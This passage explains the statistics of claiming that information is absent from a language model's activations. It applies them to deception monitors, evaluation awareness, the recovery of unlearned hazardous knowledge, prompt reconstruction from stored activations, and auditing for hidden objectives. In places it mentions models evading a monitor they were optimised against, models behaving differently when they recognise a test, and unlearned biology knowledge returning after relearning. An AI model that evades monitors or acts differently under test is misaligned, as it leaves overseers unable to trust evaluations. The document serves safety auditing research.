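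$$2 \times 4.605 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2.996}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

A balanced yes/no label has only 0.69 nats of entropy. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, the theorem allows a reader that removes a third of the uncertainty. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it to 0.05 nats takes about 200,000 examples. The complexity term is added to that.

For linear readers that predict a number, Xu and colleagues calculate the full margin, including the part due to complexity. If the vectors, labels and weights are all at most 1 in size, the margin with 10,000 examples is about 0.32 nats at 90% confidence, while the usable information is at most 0.5 nats. The margin grows roughly with the square of the vectors' length, and real activations are usually much longer than 1.

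The theorem bounds errors in both directions, but an absence claim needs a bound in only one. The reader that is best for the whole population is a fixed function, and the fitted reader's loss on the sample cannot be higher than that function's loss on the same sample. The researcher therefore only needs to allow for the chance that this one function's loss is higher on the sample than in the population. If the population is balanced by design, Hoeffding's inequality gives her a margin of about 0.05 nats with 10,000 examples at 90% confidence, without a complexity term.

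A rich probe family makes the information hard to estimate from a small sample. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 texts perfectly unless something limits its weights. The estimate is then close to 1 bit, and the upper bound is useless. A null result from a few hundred prompts has this problem at nearly every layer of a modern model.

The bound also requires the fitted probe to have the lowest loss in its family on the sample. A linear probe's loss is convex, so any minimum the optimiser reaches is the global minimum. Limiting the size of the weights bounds the log-probabilities and keeps the problem convex. A multilayer probe's loss is not convex, so training can stop at a solution whose loss is well above the family's lowest. An estimate of zero may then reflect only failed training, so researchers usually cannot get a valid upper bound this way for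 multilayer probes.

### Rare concepts

Even a tight bound can be worthless if the concept is rare, because usable information cannot exceed the entropy of the label. If a concept is true of 0.1% of inputs,

$$H(Y) = 0.001 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.001} + 0.999 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose an auditor counts a concept as absent when its usable information is below 0.05 bits. A concept with only 0.0114 bits of entropy would always pass, even if a linear probe read it perfectly, because usable information cannot exceed entropy. Under the stricter threshold of 0.01 bits that Zhang and colleagues used, the concept would still pass if a probe removed 87% of the uncertainty about it.

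Dividing the usable information by H(Y) closes this loophole because it gives the share of the uncertainty that the reader removes. It also makes the lack of data more obvious. To show that the share is below 10% for this concept, the auditor needs a margin of about 0.0008 nats, which would require about 800 million examples under the second term in the theorem. The formula is pessimistic for rare labels because it allows for the largest possible loss on every text, but 10,000 random texts would be too few under any reasonable formula, since they contain only about ten positive cases.

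She can instead collect 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Her claim then applies to that balanced mixture. A probe that does well on the mixture may still be a poor monitor. If its false-alarm rate is 1% and the concept is true of 0.1% of inputs, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

Reporting scores for individual positive and negative cases also helps, because it shows hits and false alarms that can't be seen in the average. If a probe raises the probability of the positive label from 0.1% to 50% for a rare positive case, the pointwise score of Ethayarajh and colleagues for that case is about 9 bits, but positives like it add only 0.009 bits to the average over all texts. A negative case given the same 50% probability scores −1 bit.

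A common label can also have a rare signal. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes the same model for gender on three sets of sentences. Her probe has an AUC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUC is 0.70 on a corpus in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55, statistically indistinguishable from chance, on a sample of a hundred sentences with still fewer markers.

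They assume that a fraction α of the texts carries the signal, and that the vectors for those texts form two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The other texts fall midway between them. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2$$

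where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The three terms correspond to pairs of texts in which both, one or neither carries the signal. When s is large, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. Even if every marked text is unmistakable, the ceiling is 0.755 when 30% of texts have a marker and 0.55 when 5% do. A more flexible probe cannot exceed it.

From this they derive the smallest fraction that an audit of n texts can reliably detect:

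$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{\text{alarm}} + z_{\text{power}})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

The two z values are about 1.64 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. With clusters one standard deviation apart, an audit of 400 texts can detect the signal only if at least a quarter of them carry it. With 10,000 texts, 5% is enough. Hai and Li tested their formulas on synthetic data with known answers and on six language models. They conclude that below the threshold, a failed probe should be reported as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

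The text may also contain little information about the label, as with the noisier data on which Garg tested his small transformers. He shows that a probe cannot succeed if the label does not depend on the hidden quantity the model has to infer, or if the input is too noisy to reveal that quantity. Before attributing a probe's failure to the representation, a researcher should train the strongest classifier she can on the text alone. If that classifier also fails, the probe's failure shows little about the model.

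### Positive controls

When an upper bound is unavailable or too loose, a researcher can test whether her method would have detected a signal of a given size. She plants a signal of that size in the data and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

1. Give the texts random labels, so that the activations have no real connection with them.
2. Add a fixed vector to the activations of every "yes" text, scaled so that the two groups are s standard deviations apart.
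3. Choose the layer, train the probe and test it exactly as in the real experiment.
4. Repeat with new labels and new vectors, and make s smaller until the procedure misses more than one plant in five.

A report of a null result should include the smallest signal that the procedure can still detect. The cut-off of one in five follows a convention about statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses power to decide how much data is needed to compare two probes. It gives 0.8 as the usual minimum, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. It estimates power by simulation, counting how often repeated samples of the test data give a significant result.

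The table gives the best possible AUC for each size of planted shift and the information the shift carries about a balanced label, assuming both groups are normally distributed with the same variance.

| Distance between groups (standard deviations) | Best possible AUC | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.49 bits |

If the procedure reliably detects a distance of 1 but misses a distance of 0.5, the researcher can report that a shift providing 0.16 bits would probably have shown up and that one providing 0.04 bits might not have. She can say the same about a multilayer probe, because the claim doesn't depend on training having found the best probe in the family.

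*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses two controls of this kind in testing whether a language model can tell that someone has intervened on its activations. A linear probe checks that the intervention leaves a readable trace, and a model trained to report such traces checks that the scoring procedure detects correct reports. Without both controls, a model's failure to report an intervention could mean that the trace never existed or that the scoring missed the answer.

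The study also refitted the probe 200 times per model on shuffled labels to measure how high it could score by chance. In the two main cases, the real margins were 6.3 and 3.3 standard deviations above zero, and no shuffled run reached them. One probe made no errors on 48 held-out items, but the paper does not treat this as an estimate of accuracy. A probe with a true error rate of 6% would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score on 48 items.

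A probe can also fail on a positive control, which limits what any null result from the same method can support. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs in a model's activations that its training data contained benchmark questions. It tested a linear probe on a model deliberately trained on one benchmark, with each item repeated 50 times. The model had demonstrably memorised the items, yet the probe found nothing beyond its baseline. The paper notes that it tested only one benchmark, one model and one number of repetitions, so a readable sign might appear at another level of exposure. At this level, however, a null result cannot show that a suspect model is uncontaminated, because the probe also gives a null result on a model known to be contaminated.

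Planting a shift along one direction tests only whether the probe finds shifts of that kind. A linear probe can pass that test and still miss a signal encoded in whether two signs agree, so the researcher should also plant signals of other shapes, especially the shape she suspects. Planting a signal in the activations also skips the steps by which a model would compute the concept. Training a model to have the property, as in the contamination study, tests more of those steps but makes the signal's size harder to control.

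### A worked case: the path not chosen

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model's activations, just before it picks one of two paths, contain information about the path it is about to reject. Each problem describes a small graph in words. Actions A and B each start a chain of arbitrarily named states that ends in a reward, and the model must answer with the better action. Three models scored 55% to 61% on short problems, little better than guessing, so Sion did not probe them. Gemma-4-31B-it solved all 60 short problems and 48 of 60 four-step problems.

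The choice of target needed care from the start. Sion first planned to probe for the last state on the rejected path, but in all 300 pilot problems that state was simply the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. The new target was the second state on the rejected path, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. It read the vector r at the last token before the answer and scored each candidate c by

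$$s(c \mid r) = r^{\top} U V^{\top} e(c)$$

where U and V are learned matrices and e(c) is the average of the model's input embeddings for the tokens in the candidate's name. Problems came in pairs of related variants, and a pair counted only if the probe was right on both. Independent guesses achieve this in 1 of 36 pairs, or 2.8%.

Sion fixed the probe and the criterion in advance and ran the test once, on sealed data. The probe had to beat four baselines to pass, but it beat only the weakest, a probe on the prompt's averaged word embeddings, which got no pair right. Sion's probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's chosen letter, but no activations, was right on 19.5%.

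This null result cannot mean that the information was missing. The strongest baseline uses the prompt and the chosen letter, which reveal part of the answer. In exact arithmetic, the vector before the answer almost certainly determines both, so it must contain at least the information the baseline used, and the probe did not extract it.

Sion returned to the development data to find out whether the signal or the original probe had failed. Linear probes read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, but the original probe could not reliably identify even states whose role was explicit in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path. Its weakness was that its candidate vectors came from the input embeddings, out of context. When Sion replaced them with the model's own activations at the places where each name occurs, the best versions of the probe found the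 target in up to 82% of single problems and about 69% of pairs.

This success was no easier to interpret than the failure. The second level of each graph contained only two states, one on each path, so a probe that recognises the chosen state can get the other by elimination. A control that did this was right on 82% of pairs.

Sion therefore rebuilt the task so that each path forked into a continuation that reached the reward and a dead end of the same length. The two problems in each pair differed in which continuation of the rejected path reached the reward. In the "late" version, the lines that differ come after the candidates' names, so the model's vectors for the candidates are bitwise identical in both problems. A reader with only those vectors and the chosen letter must give the same answer to both problems, so it gets exactly one right. A reader that reliably scores above 50% must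 use the vector before the answer.

Sion also had to correct the statistical test, which at first used 25% as the chance level for pairs because two independent coin flips are both right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two problems gets both right half the time, even if it has no information about the correct answers. In simulations of such a probe, the 25% test gave a false positive in every run. Before collecting the data, Sion switched to testing accuracy on single problems against 50%, which lowered the false-positive rate to about 2.5%.

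The table shows the results of two rounds in the late version, along with the positive controls. Sion had required at least 80% on the first control.

| Reading | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Control: first state on the chosen path, from 12 candidates | 39.9% | 88.6% |
| Control: continuation of the chosen path, from 2 | not used | 75.6% |
| Continuation of the rejected path, from 2 | 47.9% | 52.1% |

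In the first round, the probe could barely read something that was plainly there, so Sion classed the null as inconclusive, although the last row looks similar for both rounds. The procedure had picked a poor layer, and the probe had too few examples. At a better layer, the score on the first control rose from 39% to 62% and then 75% as the training set grew from about 218 problems to 421 and 852. For the second round, Sion added 3,000 problems, chose the layer using only the control, and evaluated on groups of problems not used in either step.

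The second null supports a claim only about this decoder and this arrangement of the prompt. The decoder finds the continuation of the chosen path three times in four but does not detectably find that of the rejected path (p = 0.18), where the interval around its accuracy runs from 48.0% to 55.7%. The claim does not extend to other decoders because U and V multiply each other, which makes the loss non-convex and the upper bound of Xu and colleagues unavailable. When the differing lines came before the candidates' names, the same decoder was right 70.3% of the time.

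The controls also tested much larger signals than the one in question. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 2 points, so the second round could reliably have detected only an advantage of about 5 or 6 points or more. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 groups of problems would have a power of about 0.35 if the true advantage were the observed 2 points. Sion decided against running it because readers could have mistaken a null result from such a weak test for a general refutation.

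## Which kind of accessibility a safety claim needs

Sion's second null result applies to one kind of decoder and one arrangement of the prompt. Before using such a result in a safety argument, a developer would have to decide whose inability to read the information matters. The table lists five claims she might want to make and the reader each one depends on.

| Claim | Reader that matters | Measure that fits | What would refute it |
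|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations do not disclose the prompt | Anyone who obtains them | Mutual information, and the best attack anyone can build | One reconstruction of private text |
| Our monitor would see the concept | The monitor itself | Its hit rate at its working threshold | Known cases that it misses |
| The model does not tell tests from deployment | The model's later layers | The change in behaviour when only the signs of a test change | A reliable change in behaviour |
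| Hazardous knowledge has been removed | Someone who can retrain the model | The cost of relearning, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | Recovery of facts that the attacker did not supply |
| The model has no hidden objective | An auditor who compares models or inputs | Error rates over many models with known objectives | Behaviour that serves the objective |

### Stored activations and the prompt

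A company that runs a language model may store activations or pass them between machines. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that outsiders could get them through leaked caches, shared computing pipelines or interfaces that expose intermediate results. The company cannot choose who gets them, so a claim that the activations do not disclose the prompt has to hold for every reader. That claim is false in principle, because a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activation vectors.

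Compressing a model does not prevent its prompts from being recovered from stored vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues ran SIPIT, their method for rebuilding prompts, on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, in about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama, and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. They also prove that the method tolerates errors in the stored vectors if each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens at that position. Adding more noise than that removes the guarantee but doesn't protect the text, because most candidates lie further apart than the closest two. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, names and digits, which are often the private part of a prompt, were among the easiest tokens to recover.

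The company can defend narrower claims, such as that a reader who has only the last vector can't use SIPIT. That claim covers only known attacks, and a better attack would undermine it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should give stored activations the same legal protection as prompts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but the researchers point out that this reasoning covers training data, not the activations that a model computes from a user's text.

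### A monitor for a concept

Here the developer wants the concept to be readable, at least by her monitor. If a probe of the same kind as the monitor fails, that counts against her claim. Success with a stronger probe doesn't support the claim, because a linear monitor may miss deception that a probe with a hidden layer can read from the activations. Usable information for the monitor's family measures how well the monitor could do after ideal training, but her claim is about the monitor she has, with its current weights and threshold.

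The higher a monitor's hit rate, the stronger the evidence that a concept is absent when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose 1% of conversations contain the concept and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. If it catches 95% of real cases, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that the concept is present from 1% to 0.05%. If it catches half of them, the probability falls only to 0.5%. Estimating the hit rate requires cases where the concept is known to be present. Even if the monitor catches 100 out of 100 such cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and higher still on text unlike the test cases. A model optimized against a particular monitor can also learn to evade it.

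### Telling tests from deployment

This claim depends on whether the rest of the model can access the information, but most of the evidence comes from linear probes at a single position. Two recent studies question what those probes measure.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's purpose from its layout, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark questions from three collections were the tests that look like tests. Ordinary use that looks like conversation came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, whose opening messages were matched in length to the benchmark questions. For ordinary use that looks like a test, Devbunova had another model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests that look like conversation, Devbunova took the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.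 Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the benchmark questions and the original chat messages, and a paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Chat messages | Chat messages rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
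| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to layout. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone, without a benchmark's layout, had almost no effect on its output. Someone using this probe to look for evaluation awareness in conversational tests would have found none.

The paired probe looks much better, but it had to separate only four sources of text and may have learned to recognise the MuTual lines by their style. Devbunova calls that dataset an approximation. The 94.5% also counts as an error only if the right label is the sender's purpose, which the rewritten text may not reveal. A model that behaves differently on anything that looks like an exam would be a problem for evaluators whether or not it can identify the question's purpose. In the experiment of Donnelly and colleagues, the section sign likewise followed the look of an exam.

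Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. But Devbunova reports that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* consistently found safety benchmarks flagged as tests when probing a different model. This result is therefore weak evidence that Llama fails to recognise safety tests.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) kept the task text fixed and varied the words around it. Noël wrote six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then paired each test wording with each ordinary one, making 36 pairs. Each pair gave one direction, the difference between the average activations under its two wordings. Noël scored each direction on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

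*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had used the same items with a single set of contrasting prompts, and concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested. A later study by Manek reported the opposite trend. Noël tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the prompts' wording, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording gave a similar slope on separate halves of the items.

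The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built with the same wording and different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Differences between models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding test items hardly helps, because the wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Two other model families showed the same general pattern, but the sizes of the effects differed.

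Noël also found that a classifier that only counts words could separate the two groups among the 400 items with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built from the same prompts with shuffled labels, which contain nothing about evaluation, reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the shuffled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompts were formatted. Noël does not conclude that this model lacks evaluation awareness, because the score comes from the best layer on a nearly flat curve and is barely defined for this model. A score similar to that of a meaningless direction is evidence that the measurement failed, and it does not settle whether the model recognises tests.

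The choice of token position can also produce a false null. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one in each pair framed as a test and the other as real use. In Nemotron3-49B, a probe at the last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance in the rest. With scores averaged over all tokens, the middle layers also separated tests from real use.

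The same study compared what the probes detect with what the models write. A second language model scored 3,000 outputs from each of six models, from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the score of the outputs stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and the mutual information between them stayed below 0.04 nats, about what random directions gave. Yet when the researchers added the direction to the activations, the average output score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The later layers can therefore respond to the direction when it is added, but it is harder to say whether they respond to it at its natural strength.

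*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case from one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. An outside evaluator declined to assess the model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The paper cites system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that models do have evaluation awareness. It does not settle whether any 2026 system card or safety case claims, based on internal representations, that a model lacks it. Such a claim would have to account for layout, wording, position and non-linear readers before it was very convincing.

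A safety argument often doesn't need to show that a model can't recognise a test. Test results still predict behaviour in deployment if signs of a test don't change what the model does. A developer can check this by giving the model the same tasks with and without those signs, in many wordings. If the model complies with 4% of harmful requests in both versions, and each version has 3,000 requests, the 95% interval for the difference is about one percentage point either side of zero. The result covers only the signs the developer thought of. The model might rely on something else that is present in both versions, such as the tidiness of the files in a simulated office.

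### Removed knowledge

Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. To check that the knowledge is gone, a developer might probe the activations for the answers to a fixed list of questions. Mutual information can't be the test, because each question on the list has one answer, so a layer that preserves the question has full mutual information with the answer, even in a model that never learned it.

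*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's representations before and after unlearning. It defines unlearned knowledge as the information about the target that only the original representation contains, and residual knowledge as the information that both contain. If both representations determine the input, each determines the other, so neither contains anything the other lacks. Under these definitions, unlearning would then never remove anything for unlimited readers. The definitions can be informative only for limited readers.

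Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, treated the weights themselves as the random quantity. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact completely if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger used an attack. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, then retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing the 628 facts doesn't help anyone guess the others, so a correct answer must come from information still in the weights.

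Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in its original training. After the retraining attack, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. As a control, they retrained a model on the birthdays of invented people, which it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so the retraining taught it little about them.

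The attack can fail even if the information is still there. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method could leave each fact stored in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not bring back others. When they first taught a model the birthdays and then applied unlearning, the attack recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three methods. They suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is easier to undo, and they advise researchers to test unlearning on knowledge from the original training. They also found that probes fail to get high accuracy on models treated with one of the methods, RMU, although other researchers have extracted the knowledge from such models with cleverly written prompts. A developer who relied on those probes would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was absent.

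Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how the output can hide what the activations contain. Suppose that some sensitive content S shifts the last vector R along a direction v. The shift depends on the content, with average $\mu_S$, plus normal noise with variance τ². The model multiplies R by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. If moving along v changes all of these scores by the same amount, the softmax cancels the change and the output Z does not reveal S. Let ε measure how far v is from this ideal, C the text so far, and N(·) the entropy power, a measure of spread. Under some independence assumptions, they prove that

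$$I(S;R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The first bound depends on the layers that compute R, but changing only the output step can reduce the second to zero. An unlearning method can therefore stop a model from outputting information without changing what its layers compute.

To test whether this happens, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output step on the activations at each layer, using part of the material the model was supposed to forget, and then tested it on the rest. The correct answer to one question about a news article was 2005. Models treated with three unlearning methods gave 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the new output step at layer 28 gave 2005 for all three. RMU, which had looked robust to linear probes, also leaked under this test.

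Attackers who have the weights can also train the model further. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered 26% of questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Three passes over a small set of forgotten examples raised its accuracy to 51%, and training on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's own protection added, accuracy reached only 36% after 60 examples. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the well-known unlearning methods it compared could prevent relearning on WMDP-Bio once the attacker tried enough learning rates. Evidence that a defence withstands one attack with fixed settings therefore supports only a claim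 about that attack.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on benign data that doesn't include it. The paper's baseline is a model retrained without the forgotten data, which ideally should not recover it. Without such a control, a researcher can't tell relearning from learning for the first time.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right. Part of the rise from 26% to 51% in the relearning experiment could therefore come from the model learning test-taking shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and scored answers one at a time so the model couldn't compare them.

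*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to exclude documents about dangerous biology, rather than removing the knowledge from a finished model. The strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, while earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' biological knowledge, but it quickly undid a protection that the researchers had added to a finished model. Because the baseline was an unfiltered model with the same architecture and amount of training, these results are good evidence that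 the filtered models lacked the knowledge, rather than having it in a suppressed form.

Yet the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when a passage in the prompt contained the answer. Filtering therefore supports the claim that a model does not know the facts, but not the claim that it can't help someone who supplies them. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

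*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 unlearning methods by how much each one changes the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights. When tested with Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, three of the methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1%, which makes it hard to believe they removed much. RMU changed it by 7%, but also by 6% on harmless texts from the same fields. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change doesn't prove removal.

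A developer can use the online code to measure how hard relearning is, in bits. Suppose each held-out fact is tested by a four-way question, so that encoding the answer takes 2 bits with a model that doesn't know the fact. After retraining on other facts, an unlearned model answers correctly 80% of the time, giving its choice 80% probability and splitting the rest evenly. Encoding the answer then takes 1.04 bits on average. At least 0.96 bits per fact survived the unlearning, provided that a model that never knew the facts would still need 2 bits after the same retraining.

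### A hidden objective

A hidden objective does not vary within one model, so an auditor who wants to use probes has to compare models. The matched pairs of models from O'Brien and colleagues, which share an architecture but differ in training data, are an example of such a comparison for knowledge.

Her sample size is then the number of models. Suppose she trains three models with a hidden objective and three without, and fixes a scoring rule before she looks at them. If all three models with the objective score higher than all three without, the probability of that result by luck alone is one in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three models out of six.

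To claim that another model has no hidden objective, an auditor also needs to know how often her rule misses one. If it flags 29 out of 29 models known to have hidden objectives, she can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10% of objectives installed in the same way. Few auditors will have 29 such models. An objective that arose by accident in training may leave different traces from one that researchers installed on purpose.

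The other option is to test for consequences that vary with the input. An auditor who suspects that a model secretly favours one company's products can ask for the same recommendation many times with the company names swapped. A consistent preference for one name would count against the claim. If none of 10,000 answers shows a preference, she can say with 95% confidence that the model acts on the objective in fewer than 0.03% of requests of this kind. That would still allow up to 300 cases a day in a service that handles a million such requests daily. The test also can't rule out a model that acts on the objective only in response to a trigger that her prompts don't contain.

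### Wording a claim of absence

To make a defensible claim about a failed probe, researchers need to specify the texts, layers, family of readers, amount of training data, baseline, upper bound in bits and smallest signal the method can detect. For example, suppose a researcher asks whether a model's activations reveal that a harmful request comes from a published safety benchmark rather than a real user.

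| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | Harmful requests in English, half from benchmarks and half from real users, all rewritten with the same ten templates |
| Layers and position | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, last token of the prompt, chosen in advance |
| Family of readers | Linear probes with weights limited so that no label gets a probability below 1% |
| Training data | 10,000 requests |
| Baseline | A classifier that reads the text extracts 0.30 bits; probes fitted to shuffled labels have a training loss of 0.98 bits |
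| Upper bound | 0.13 bits, at 90% confidence |
| Smallest detectable signal | A planted shift of one standard deviation, found in 98 of 100 reruns; half a standard deviation, found in 60 |

The upper bound has two parts. The best probe at any of the four layers had a training loss of 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so it extracted 0.04 bits from the sample. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality, with a 10% risk of error spread over four layers, adds 0.09 bits. She can then write:

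"For harmful requests in English from these sources, rewritten with these templates, no linear probe with limited weights can extract more than 0.13 bits about the source from the last token at layers 8, 16, 24 or 32 (90% confidence, 10,000 requests). A classifier that reads the text extracts 0.30 bits. Our procedure would probably have found a shift of one standard deviation in the activations, but could have missed a smaller one."

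The bound covers probes she never tried, but only within a weak family, because limiting the weights this tightly also limits what a probe can do with long activation vectors. The planted shift tests only one shape of signal. She can't conclude from either that the model fails to recognise safety benchmarks, since that depends on its later layers. If she had planned to use this kind of linear probe as a monitor, though, the result would be a good reason to change the plan.
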